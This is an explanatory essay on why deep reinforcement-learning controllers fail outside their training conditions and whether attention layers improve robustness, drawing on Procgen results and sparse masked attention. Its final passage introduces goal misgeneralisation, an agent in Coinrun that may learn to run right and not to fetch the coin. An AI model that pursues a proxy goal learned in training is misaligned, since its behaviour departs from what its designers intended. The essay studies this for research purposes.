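# Why Deep Reinforcement-Learning Controllers Fail in Novel Environments, and Whether Attention Makes Them More Robust

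## Learned controllers, unfamiliar conditions and attention

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to control something, such as a video-game character, a legged robot or a drone. The network takes actions, the environment returns a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that it repeats what scored well. Engineers have used it to build strong players of Go and Atari games and to make robots walk. The resulting controllers often do well in the conditions they trained in but badly after a change that a person would handle easily, such as a new background colour, a heavier leg or an odd starting position.

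One proposed remedy is to build attention into the controller's network. Attention is an operation in which a network computes, for each input, how much weight to give each part of that input. It is the core of the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and since about 2020 it has spread through computer vision as well. Whether it also makes controllers more robust is an empirical question, and a hard one to answer because "robust" has several meanings, and a controller that is robust in one sense may not be in another.

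### How a policy learns from reward

A policy, or controller, is the function that maps a system's observations to its actions; here it is always a neural network. At each step, the policy outputs an action, and the environment moves to a new state and produces a numerical reward. An episode is one complete run, and the return is the total reward the policy collects in it. Many algorithms discount later rewards. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a discount of 0.99 per step, in which a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the faster route gives a higher discounted return.

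Value-based algorithms train a network to estimate the return that will follow each action in each state, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the policy directly to raise expected return, using value estimates only as an aid, if at all. Both need exploration, which means sometimes trying actions that don't currently look best, because some of them may turn out to be better.

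Training uses only situations that the policy has been in. If two policies choose the same actions in every state they reach during training, they earn the same training return even if they act differently everywhere else, so training does not favor either one. The problem gets worse as the policy improves, because a walking controller that no longer stumbles gathers no more experience of stumbling.

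In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested how well training return predicts robustness. They trained controllers for five simulated machines with seven variants of PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm, then added noise to the sensors, motors or physics, or shifted physical constants such as mass and friction. A two-legged walker trained with perfect sensors earned a return of about 3,724 with perfect sensors and 938 at a noise level of 0.4. Training return correlated negatively with robustness in eighteen of the twenty combinations of machine and disturbance, and for one machine with noisy sensors the correlation was −0.95. Each correlation uses only seven points, and several share the same training returns, so no single one is strong evidence. Even so, the results don't support choosing a controller by its training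 return.

### Learning by copying

Imitation learning trains a controller without rewards, using recordings of what an expert observed and did. The training resembles teaching a network to label photographs, except that a controller's actions affect what it observes next, as when a driver turns the wheel. One mistake can therefore take the policy somewhere the expert never went, where it has no example of how to recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a policy that errs with probability ε per step in the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when it is in control. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is up to 10 mistakes, whereas the error rate on the recordings would suggest 0.1. In the paper's remedy, DAgger, the learner takes control, the expert gives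 the right action for each state the learner reaches, and these answers are added to the training data before the process repeats.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, can make the problem worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that the execution error of any smooth, deterministic imitator can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the machine naturally damps out disturbances. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth, as can imitators trained on expert demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states.

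A policy can therefore match the recordings almost perfectly and still leave the road. Only a closed-loop test, in which the policy's own actions determine what it observes next, would reveal this. Comparisons of network designs that use imitation also need care because, unlike a reinforcement-learning policy, an imitator without something like DAgger is not trained in the states that its own mistakes lead to.

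### Contexts and the generalisation gap

We can describe new conditions exactly by indexing them with a context c, which stands for whatever stays fixed during an episode but can differ between episodes. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a robot's mass, its payload and the surface underfoot as examples. In a video game, c may be the random number the program uses to generate a level. Each c picks out one environment, and the whole family of environments is called a contextual Markov decision process. Often the policy cannot read c and has to infer it, as a driver infers ice from a skid. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), a single racing policy has to drive 100 vehicles it never trained on, relying only on its recent experience of each.

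Much of the vocabulary comes from Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They separate a set of training contexts from a set of test contexts and allow the policy no further training in the second, which makes the test zero-shot. Write R(π, C) for the average return of policy π over the contexts in a set C. The generalisation gap is then

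$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, C_{\text{train}}) - R(\pi, C_{\text{test}}).$$

The test contexts may come from the training distribution, which is the range of conditions the policy met in training and how often each occurred. They may also be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that the training distribution did not contain them or almost never produced them. Fresh levels from the same level generator come from the training distribution, while a real robot usually presents OOD conditions to a policy trained in a simulator. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training on a limited number of contexts typically produces an overfitted policy, even when the training and test contexts come from the same distribution.

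The gap is easy to misread. Suppose policy A earns 90 in training contexts and 70 in test contexts, while policy B earns 20 and 19. B has a gap of 1 and A a gap of 20, yet A is the better policy everywhere anyone measured. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of 0. This happens with real networks too. Horsch, Engwegen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization*, compared a convolutional network (CNN) with one that adds attention on games from Procgen, a suite whose levels a program generates. Two of the games gave these average returns:

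| Game | Network | Training levels | Unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaper | CNN | 4.11 | 3.71 | 0.40 |
| Leaper | Attention | 9.74 | 8.88 | 0.86 |
| Chaser | CNN | 7.80 | 6.12 | 1.68 |
| Chaser | Attention | 3.19 | 2.71 | 0.48 |

In both games the network with the smaller gap earned less on unseen levels. The ranking of the two designs also reverses between the games, so conclusions about attention should not rest on a single environment.

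Kirk and colleagues recommend test return as the main measure and the gap between training and test return as a supplement. They keep the gap because benchmarks seldom resemble the conditions in which a policy will be deployed. In those conditions, a policy whose score barely changes between training and testing may be safer than one with a higher test score but a larger drop. That seems right, but only among policies that can do the task.

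### Average and worst case

Both terms in the gap are averages, which can hide severe failure in a single condition. For example, suppose policy A earns a return of 100 on three road surfaces and 0 on a fourth, while policy B earns 60 on all four. A has the better average (75 to 60), but B has the better worst case (60 to 0). Which policy counts as robust depends on what a return of 0 means, and A is fine if it means only a lost game.

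Training methods differ in which of the two they pursue. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's physics, sensors or appearance at random during training, and *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its goal as the best policy on average over those variations. Robust reinforcement learning instead looks for the policy with the best minimum,

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{c \in C}\ R(\pi, c),$$

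which *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states for a set of possible physical dynamics. Aiming at the minimum has a price. In the benchmark suite *RRLS* (2024), RARL, a method that trains the policy against an adversary, did worse on average than the ordinary algorithm TD3 in most environments, despite better worst-case scores. Another method, M2TD3, beat TD3 on average too, so the price is not a law of nature. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic, since it treats the environment as an opponent, and points to compromises that concentrate on a chosen fraction of the possible dynamics. There is a practical difficulty as well: nobody can test every context, so a finite set of trials supports at most a statistical bound on how often a policy fails.

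### Five kinds of novelty

It also matters what has changed. Kirk and colleagues use a self-driving car to illustrate this. Weather and daylight alter what the camera records, the road surface alters how the car responds, the city alters where it starts, and the destination alters what earns reward. With opponents added, it is convenient to sort novelty into five kinds:

- Changed appearance: the same game level against a different background.
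- Changed physics: the same robot with a heavier load.
- Unfamiliar states: the same robot, on the same floor, halfway through a fall.
- Changed layout or task: a maze with its walls, or its goal, in new places.
- An adapting opponent: a Go player who looks for moves that the program answers badly and then repeats them.

Different kinds of novelty make different demands on a policy. When only the appearance changes, the right action stays the same and the policy needs to ignore the difference. When the physics changes, the right action can change while the camera image stays the same, so the policy has to detect a difference that no single image shows. One bad step can also lead to unfamiliar states without any change of context. Kirk and colleagues observe that an opponent fits the formalism if one treats the other player as part of the environment's dynamics, but an opponent who has studied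 the policy π chooses the context c after seeing it, so the policy's worst performance across contexts matters far more than its average. Kirk and colleagues doubt that any method can improve generalisation in every setting, and suspect that gains in some settings may worsen performance in others.

### What attention computes

Attention works on a collection of inputs, each a list of numbers: patches of an image, nearby vehicles, readings from joints. The network multiplies each input by learned matrices to get a key, which serves for matching, and a value, which carries content. It computes a query in the same way from whatever part of the network needs information. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, combined them as

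$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a key. The product QKᵀ scores every query against every key. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying these weights by V gives a weighted average of the values. The scores are divided by √d because they grow with d, and very large scores leave almost no gradient for training.

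For example, a driving policy might have three inputs, a pedestrian, a parked car and a billboard, with keys of length d = 4. If the query is (2, 0, 1, 1) and the keys are (2, 1, 1, 1), (0, 2, 1, 1) and (0, 3, 1, −1), the scores are 6, 2 and 0. Dividing them by √4 gives 3, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 23.80, gives weights of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If the values rate how much braking each object warrants from 0 to 10, and are 10, 2 and 0, the output is 8.67.

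In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the same inputs, so each patch of an image, for example, can use information from every other patch. In cross-attention, the queries come from one source and the keys and values from another, as when a written instruction supplies the queries and a camera image supplies the keys and values.

### Fully connected layers, convolutions and vision transformers

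A fully connected layer also computes weighted sums, but after training its weights are the same for every input. Suppose such a layer had the weights 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the pedestrian and the billboard swapped places in the input list. The values would then be 0, 2 and 10, and the output would fall from 8.67 to 0.65. Attention would still give 8.67, because each weight depends on a key and the key moves with its object. Attention on its own therefore does not account for order or position, so transformers add information about position to each input.

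A convolution slides one small filter, perhaps three pixels by three, across an image and applies the same fixed weights at every position. A convolutional neural network (CNN) stacks many such layers. The design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together (locality) and that shifting a pattern across the image should shift the response without otherwise changing it (translation equivariance). Both assumptions suit photographs well. However, a CNN needs a stack of layers to relate two distant corners of an image, while a single attention layer connects every pair of positions.

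*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which uses no convolutions. A ViT cuts an image into square patches; for example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16. It flattens each patch into 768 numbers, multiplies them by a learned matrix and adds a learned code for the patch's position. The patches then pass through layers that alternate self-attention with a small fully connected network, which processes each patch separately. The position codes initially contain no information about which patches are adjacent, so the network has to learn this from data.

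In image-classification experiments, which did not involve controllers, how well ViTs performed relative to CNNs depended heavily on the amount of training data. After training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong regularisation, ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than CNNs of similar size. After pretraining on collections of 14 to 300 million images, they approached or beat the best CNNs.

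Control policies often combine convolution and attention. In the attention policy of Horsch and colleagues, a CNN first turns the screen into a grid of features, and attention then relates those features to one another. When that policy beats a plain CNN, the result supports adding attention to convolution rather than using attention alone.

### Why attention might help, and why it might not

Attention might make a policy more robust by giving irrelevant inputs little weight, such as the billboard's 0.042. The policy should then hardly react when those inputs change, so new scenery should hurt it less than a CNN of the same size. However, softmax weights never reach zero, and a camera image has many irrelevant patches whose small weights can add up.

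Attention can process a varying number of objects, since the same learned matrices serve three road users or thirty. But Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) showed in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the attention scores stay within a range of width δ, no weight among n items can exceed e^δ/n, so every weight shrinks towards zero as n grows. Suppose the one relevant object scores 5 and all others 0. It gets 0.91 of the weight among 16 objects, 0.48 among 160, and only 0.13 among 1,000. Veličković and colleagues also trained a small network to find the largest of up to 16 items, and its weights were sharp on sets of that size but flattened out on larger ones. They suggest sharpening the softmax at test time, which they describe as an ad hoc fix. An attention policy trained on quieter streets may therefore handle a crowded one poorly, even though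 the network can process it.

Attention is also attractive because its weights depend on the current state. When the pedestrian steps back onto the pavement, the keys and weights change, but the learned matrices stay the same. This might let a policy handle a new combination of familiar things. If the policy attends to the last few seconds as well as the current image, it might also detect a heavier load or a slippery floor from how the machine has just responded.

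But the formula does not determine which inputs receive the weight. Suppose that in training the same billboard stood at every crossing where braking earned reward. Training could then easily give the billboard the key (4, 0, 1, 1) and the value 10. Its score is 10, or 5 after division, and the weights become 0.117 for the pedestrian, 0.016 for the parked car and 0.867 for the billboard. The policy brakes at every training crossing and earns an excellent return. If the pedestrian is removed, the output is still 9.86, which is close to full braking for an empty road. *SSA* (2025) describes a related fault in transformers, in which one input of large magnitude can absorb nearly all the weight whether or not it is relevant to the task.

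Horsch and colleagues argue that whatever mechanism a network uses to discard irrelevant input must itself work on unfamiliar input, or the problem only moves to that mechanism. They mapped the attention weights of their plain attention policy in an unseen level of the game Dodgeball and found them concentrated on the agent and several enemies at once, which they judged a poor basis for generalising. This is a single image from one game, but the billboard example would lead us to expect this kind of failure.

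The other doubt is whether reinforcement learning provides enough varied data to train a ViT, which has to learn the locality and translation equivariance that a CNN starts with. An agent may see millions of frames, but they often come from a handful of scenes. If that variety is too limited, a ViT trained from scratch in a narrow simulator should generalise worse than a CNN. Pretraining on a large image collection might close the gap, but then some of the improvement would be due to the pretraining. Separating the effects of architecture and pretraining requires an ablation, an experiment that changes the architecture while keeping the network's size, data and training method the same.

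## Game agents trained on a limited set of levels

Games with computer-generated levels let researchers control how varied a policy's training is. They can train the policy on 200 levels or 10,000, then test it on new levels that keep the same rules and reward and differ only in layout and appearance. Policies often fail on the new levels even though these come from the same distribution as the training levels.

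### Procgen and its protocol

Most of the evidence comes from Procgen, a suite of 16 small video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A single integer determines each level, including its layout, background, the look of its objects, and where and when enemies appear. In Coinrun, the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. In Dodgeball, the player throws balls at enemies in a room where touching a wall is fatal, and in Heist, the player collects coloured keys to reach a locked gem. The policy receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and picks one of 15 actions.

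The benchmark has two settings, and later papers often use the one that needs less compute. In that setting, a policy trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps. The researchers then measure its average return on levels from the full range, with no further training.

The number 200 is deliberately small. A year earlier Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, had trained agents on an early version of Coinrun with anything from 100 levels to an unlimited supply. They compared a simple three-layer CNN with a 15-layer one called IMPALA-CNN, which later became the standard network for Procgen. These are the percentages of levels solved:

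| Training levels | 3-layer CNN, training | 3-layer CNN, unseen | 15-layer CNN, training | 15-layer CNN, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks lose about a third of their success on unseen levels, but with 16,000 the drop almost disappears. With 500 levels, the two networks are within 1.3 percentage points of each other in training, yet the deeper one solves ten percentage points more of the unseen levels. So changing the network can improve generalisation without any attention.

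The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a simple maze game from the same paper, training on 16,000 levels still left a gap of about 12 points, which closed only at around 128,000. Across Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. They also found that in many of the games, adding levels beyond a certain point raised the score on the training levels themselves, which is unusual in machine learning. They attribute this to easy levels teaching skills that help with harder ones.

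### How a policy memorises levels

A policy can score well on 200 levels without learning to play the game in general. Eight yes-or-no features are enough to tell 200 levels apart, since 2⁸ is 256, and each observation contains 12,288 numbers, so a patch of background is usually enough to identify the level. Procgen's games are also deterministic, so a sequence of actions that solved a level once will solve it again. A network that identifies the level and repeats the actions that worked there can get as much reward in training as one that responds to the obstacles.

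In an extreme version of this, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on the same levels in the same order every time. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the levels at random, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021) argue in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that agents learn to identify levels partly because of the training algorithm. PPO agents that learn from images usually use one network to output both the policy and an estimate of future return. Raileanu and Fergus describe two levels of the game Ninja that open with the same situation, in which the agent should move right. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50. With Procgen's usual discount of 0.999 per step, the reward of 10 at the end is worth 9.76 at the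 start of the short level and 9.51 at the start of the long one. To predict that difference from the first image, the network has to use the decoration, such as a black background in one level and a blue one in the other, because nothing else in the image distinguishes them. The agent in the paper did estimate a higher return for the short level.

The network that chooses the actions then also contains the features that encode the background. Raileanu and Fergus used separate networks for the policy and the value estimate, and penalized policy features that revealed which of two frames came earlier in an episode. Together, these changes set a new record on unseen Procgen levels without using attention.

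### Unseen levels as a partially observed problem

There is another difficulty besides memorisation. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that a policy that is optimal on every training level can be the wrong one for a new level, even if its network generalises as well as one could hope.

Their example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can follow a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos the map works every time, because the robot has learned to read those particular maps perfectly, so training favours the map. If the robot misreads one new map in five, it will find the otters in only 80% of new zoos, compared with 95% if it had looked through the windows.

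Nothing is hidden from this robot in the ordinary sense, since the map shows where the otters are. But a limited set of maps is compatible with many ways of reading maps, and the robot can't tell which of them is correct. Ghosh and colleagues treat that missing knowledge as a hidden part of the state. Let D be the training data and P(M | D) the probability, given those data, that M is the true environment. At the start of each episode, draw one M from this distribution and do not reveal it to the policy. If J_M(π) is the return of policy π in M, the return to maximise is

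$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right].$$

They prove that this equals the expected return at test time, provided the probabilities start from a correct prior. The resulting decision problem is partially observed, even when each M on its own is fully observed. In such problems the best policy generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to randomize its actions.

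A guessing game shows why. An agent sees a picture and names what is in it. A correct answer ends the episode, while a wrong one costs 1 point and the agent tries again with the same picture, up to 20 times. On the training pictures the agent knows every answer and loses nothing. Suppose that for a new picture the evidence supports three labels with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Four policies then have these expected returns:

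| Policy on the new picture | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always give the most likely label | −8.0 |
| Guess uniformly among the three | −2.0 |
| Guess at random, in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities | −1.7 |
| Try the most likely label first, then the next | −0.5 |

The first policy is wrong with probability 0.4, and when it is, it repeats its mistake 20 times. The last policy needs memory and makes 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 mistakes on average. Ghosh and colleagues show that the square-root rule is the best policy without memory. The first and last policies score the same on the training pictures, so an algorithm that treats the training set as the whole problem ranks them equally. When Ghosh and colleagues ran a version of this game with photographs of clothing, the standard algorithm DQN learned the first policy.

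In Procgen games, an agent's score on unseen levels can depend heavily on how it picks actions from its policy. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) trained PPO agents on eight of the games for 8 million steps and tested each in two ways, either sampling actions from the policy's probabilities or always taking the most probable action. On unseen levels of the digging game Miner, sampling scored 5.93 and always taking the most probable action scored 0.60, below the 1.17 scored by pressing buttons at random. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes the most probable action may keep repeating a failing move that random play would escape, though the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. In Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action scored higher than sampling.

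Ghosh and colleagues also based a training method on their argument. It trains four policies on overlapping subsets of the levels, penalises them for disagreeing, and combines them into one policy that can still take any action that at least one of them favours. It beat PPO on unseen levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in Bigfish. When they cut the Maze training set to 50 levels, PPO's score on unseen mazes fell during training to below that of the untrained network, which acts at random. Their method avoided this decline.

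They conclude that no choice of network can fully solve the problem. In the guessing game, a better network might raise the 0.6 to 0.9, which would cut the first policy's expected loss from 8 points to 2. This is the kind of large gain one could hope for from attention. But whenever the policy was wrong, it would still repeat the same answer 20 times.

### Earlier attempts with attention

The first prominent attempt was *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues, 2018). Its network treats each cell of a CNN's feature map as an object and relates the objects by self-attention. The main test was Box-World, a room of coloured keys and locked boxes in which the agent must open boxes in the right order to reach a gem. After training on levels whose solutions involved one to four boxes, the attention agent solved over 88% of levels that required six, eight or ten.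 The convolutional agent solved 5% of the six-box levels and none of the longer ones. On levels that required key and lock pairings not needed in any training solution, the attention agent scored 97% and the convolutional agent 13%.

These effects are large, but they are limited evidence about Procgen. The convolutional agent was already weaker before the test, having solved under 75% of its training levels, compared with more than 98% for the attention agent. Box-World also generates so many levels that an agent almost never sees the same one twice, so it has little to memorise. When Zambaldi and colleagues tested agents for the strategy game StarCraft II with five soldiers instead of two, the advantage of attention varied widely between runs and was smaller in larger networks.

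A plain vision transformer (ViT) did badly on Procgen. In *SiT*, Weissenbacher, Agarwal and Kawahara (2024) trained several networks on four of the games and rescaled the scores on unseen levels so that 100% is the maximum achievable. The ViT averaged 5.9% and a small CNN 30.4%. Their symmetry-invariant transformer reached 49.1% and a variant reached 51.7%, similar to the 48.2% of a CNN with nine times as many parameters.

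The design replaces a ViT's position codes with learned weights that depend on how two patches lie relative to each other. Pairs with the same spacing share a weight, so the network can treat a scene and its rotated copy alike without learning this from examples. The benefit was largest in Caveflyer, where the design scored 59.7% against 4.0% for the small CNN. The spaceship in that game can turn in any direction, so rotation is a symmetry of the game. In Starpilot and Fruitbot, the basic design did slightly worse than the small CNN. The benefit came mainly from an assumption that suited the game, which plain attention lacks. Weissenbacher and colleagues add that ViTs need different training settings from CNNs and that a thorough search for good settings would have taken too much computation, so ViTs may be capable of more than the 5.9% suggests.

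### Sparse masked attention

Horsch and colleagues build their policies on the relational design. Each cell of the CNN's feature map, combined with a code for its position, becomes one input, or token, for attention. After several layers of self-attention, a final attention layer combines the tokens into a single vector, and a small network turns that vector into an action.

Since softmax alone never gives a token zero weight, Horsch and colleagues add a switch to each pair of tokens. In every layer, a second set of learned queries and keys, separate from those used for attention, gives each pair (i, j) a score m_ij. The network then draws

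$$M_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\left(\sigma(m_{ij} + \beta)\right),$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how many switches are on at the start of training. If M_ij is 0, the network deletes that attention weight and rescales the rest to sum to 1. A random on-or-off choice has no gradient, so training uses a standard approximation (the Gumbel-Softmax trick) to adjust the scores.

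A loss encourages the network to turn switches off. Information can travel indirectly, such as from token 3 to token 2 in one layer and from token 2 to token 1 in the next, so the method counts complete paths from the input tokens to the output. Each layer also passes every token straight through to the next, so a layer with switches M contributes the matrix M + I, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying these matrices together, and then by the switches of the final layer, gives the number of open paths from each token.

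Take three tokens and one layer of self-attention. With every switch on, each row of M + I sums to 4, which makes 12 paths in all. Now suppose that the only open switches let token 1 read token 2, and let the output read token 1. Two paths remain: token 1 reaches the output directly, and token 2 reaches it through token 1. Token 3 has no path, so nothing that happens in its part of the image can affect the action through attention. The loss is

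$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\alpha - \frac{\text{open paths}}{\text{possible paths}}\right)^{2}\right].$$

In the main experiments α is 0.05, so training pushes the network towards keeping 5% of the possible paths. The example keeps 2 of 12 paths, or 17%, so the loss would push the network to close more.

The rival approach masks the image before it reaches the policy, which researchers have also done to hide distracting backgrounds. A separate CNN takes the whole image as input and computes how much of each pixel to let through. Horsch and colleagues object that a change anywhere in the image may therefore alter the mask everywhere. In the first layer of their own network, each switch depends on only two tokens.

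Counting combinations shows why this could matter. Suppose an image has 64 tokens and each can take one of ten familiar forms. Any two positions have only 100 possible pairs of forms, and 200 levels may well cover most of them. There are 10⁶⁴ possible whole images, and training will cover almost none. A new level made of familiar pieces is therefore new to the image mask but mostly familiar to the first layer's switches. The argument is weaker for later layers, where each token already contains information from others, though Horsch and colleagues reply that sparse early layers limit this mixing. The argument also assumes familiar pieces. If the new level has a texture the CNN has never processed, the tokens themselves are unfamiliar, and considering them in pairs doesn't help.

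### What the two tables show

Horsch and colleagues trained each network on ten Procgen games, with 200 training levels, 25 million steps and ten random seeds per game, and tested it on 100 unseen levels. The table gives the average return on training levels and then on unseen levels. The second column gives a reference value from Cobbe and colleagues, the score of a policy that trained without seeing the screen.

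| Game | No screen | CNN | Plain attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 1 | 9.73 / 2.35 | 14.42 / 11.32 | 26.51 / 21.61 |
| Fruitbot | −1.5 | 31.15 / 27.68 | 31.45 / 30.07 | 32.49 / 30.74 |
| Coinrun | 5 | 9.78 / 8.92 | 9.68 / 8.42 | 9.51 / 8.84 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 6.90 / 2.19 | 5.33 / 3.85 | 13.24 / 10.95 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 7.41 / 1.98 | 6.46 / 2.62 | 8.36 / 4.12 |
| Starpilot | 2.5 | 44.68 / 42.56 | 37.27 / 36.69 | 48.61 / 46.38 |
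| Climber | 2 | 8.42 / 5.01 | 7.69 / 5.71 | 9.19 / 6.76 |
| Maze | 5 | 9.26 / 4.69 | 5.78 / 4.88 | 9.77 / 5.41 |
| Chaser | 0.5 | 7.80 / 6.12 | 3.19 / 2.71 | 9.33 / 8.73 |
| Leaper | 3 | 4.11 / 3.71 | 9.74 / 8.88 | 9.75 / 9.11 |

On unseen levels, plain attention has a higher mean score than the CNN in seven of the ten games, but four of those wins are weak evidence of better generalisation. In Leaper, the CNN scored 4.11 on its own training levels, not far above the 3 that a policy scores without seeing the screen. It had failed to learn the game, so it had little to carry over to new levels. In Maze, both networks scored slightly below the no-screen policy on unseen levels. Attention's score dropped less between training and unseen levels (0.90, against 4.57 for the CNN) because it had barely learned the training mazes. In Climber, the difference of 0.70 is not much larger than attention's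 standard error of 0.56.

Heist gives a reward of 10 for the gem and nothing otherwise, so the scores imply that the CNN solved about 20% of unseen levels and the attention agent about 26%. Random play solved about 32% in Keshari's tests. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, because the levels and the rule for picking actions can differ. In Keshari's Heist runs, changing that rule moved the score from 2.88 to 0.45. Still, a comparison between two policies that both do worse than random play is poor evidence for either design. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) describes Maze and Heist as the hardest Procgen games for generalisation and notes that, for years, methods barely beat random play on them.

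The results in the remaining three games, Bigfish, Fruitbot and Dodgeball, do favor attention. In Fruitbot the two networks scored almost the same in training, but the attention network scored 2.39 higher on unseen levels, with standard errors below 0.3. In Dodgeball the CNN scored higher in training but lower on unseen levels.

Attention's three losses should also be checked against training scores. In Chaser (2.71 against 6.12) and Starpilot (36.69 against 42.56), it was already far behind on the training levels, so it lost because it learned less. Its standard error in Chaser is also very large relative to its low mean, which suggests that a few of the ten runs learned the game and most did not. Coinrun is the only loss that weaker learning doesn't explain, because the training scores were nearly equal but attention scored 0.50 less on unseen levels.

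So three games support the claim that plain attention generalises better than a CNN, and one contradicts it. This is much weaker support than seven out of ten suggests. Comparing the gaps between training and test scores would favour attention even more, since its gap is smaller in eight games, but in six of those it also had the lower training score.

Sparse attention has the highest mean score on unseen levels in nine games, and in Coinrun it trails the CNN by only 0.08. Compared with plain attention, it raises this score from 3.85 to 10.95 in Dodgeball and from 2.71 to 8.73 in Chaser, but only from 8.42 to 8.84 in Coinrun.

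Horsch and colleagues attribute these gains to the removal of information that the policy would otherwise overfit to. But the mask also made Dodgeball and Chaser easier to learn, raising their training scores from 5.33 to 13.24 and from 3.19 to 9.33 respectively. Less overfitting alone would be expected to raise scores on unseen levels and leave training scores about the same. The two effects may be connected, because a policy that ignores irrelevant detail can use what it learned on one training level to solve the next. Cobbe and colleagues use the same kind of transfer between levels to explain why larger training sets can raise training scores. The mask may also stabilise the training of attention networks, and these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

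The sparse policy generalizes poorly in Maze. It scores 9.77 out of 10 on the 200 training mazes but 5.41 on new ones, barely above the no-screen policy, so it has learned very little about mazes in general. Horsch and colleagues expected little benefit here because finding a route requires seeing almost the whole picture. When they varied α, every level of sparsity they tried helped in Dodgeball, where a player mostly needs to watch its immediate surroundings. The choice of α made much less difference in Maze.

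A fourth network, which applies an image mask before plain attention, gives some support to the argument for pairwise masks. On unseen levels, it scored below the sparse policy in all ten games and below plain attention in six. However, the image mask can partly dim a pixel, while the pairwise mask either keeps or drops each pair and has a loss that forces it to be sparse. A fairer test would force both masks to discard the same amount.

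### Training settings and the choice of baseline

All four networks used the same PPO settings in every game. Horsch and colleagues acknowledge that tuning for each game could make the CNN and plain attention more comparable, and they take the sparse policy's success without tuning as a sign of its robustness. Not needing tuning is an advantage for someone choosing a network, but the shared settings make it harder to tell whether attention generalises better. The failures in Leaper and Chaser look like ones that different settings might fix, and one of those results counts for attention and the other against it.

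The CNN may also be a weak baseline for a reason unrelated to attention. The standard IMPALA-CNN flattens its feature maps into one long list of numbers and feeds it to a fully connected layer, which holds 84% of the network's parameters. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein et al., 2025) replaces the flattening with an average over each feature map. On all 16 Procgen games, its largest network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest standard one, with 35% fewer parameters. Averaging makes a network less sensitive to where in the image something appears, and the gains were largest in games where the view does not follow the player.

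An attention policy also avoids flattening the feature map, because it keeps the cells separate and combines them at the end. Some of its advantage over the CNN in Bigfish, Fruitbot and Dodgeball could therefore come from dropping a poor final layer. Trumpp and colleagues cite an earlier case in which researchers credited a more elaborate network for a gain that came mostly from splitting the feature maps into tokens. Adding an averaging CNN to Horsch and colleagues' comparison would show how much of the difference is due to attention.

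## An agent that learned the wrong goal

Procgen's unseen levels share the rules and reward of the training levels, but they also share regularities that nobody intended as rules. In Coinrun, for example, the coin always lies at the far right. A policy can pass the test by learning either to collect the coin or to run to the right-hand end, and we can't tell which from its score.

### The moved coin

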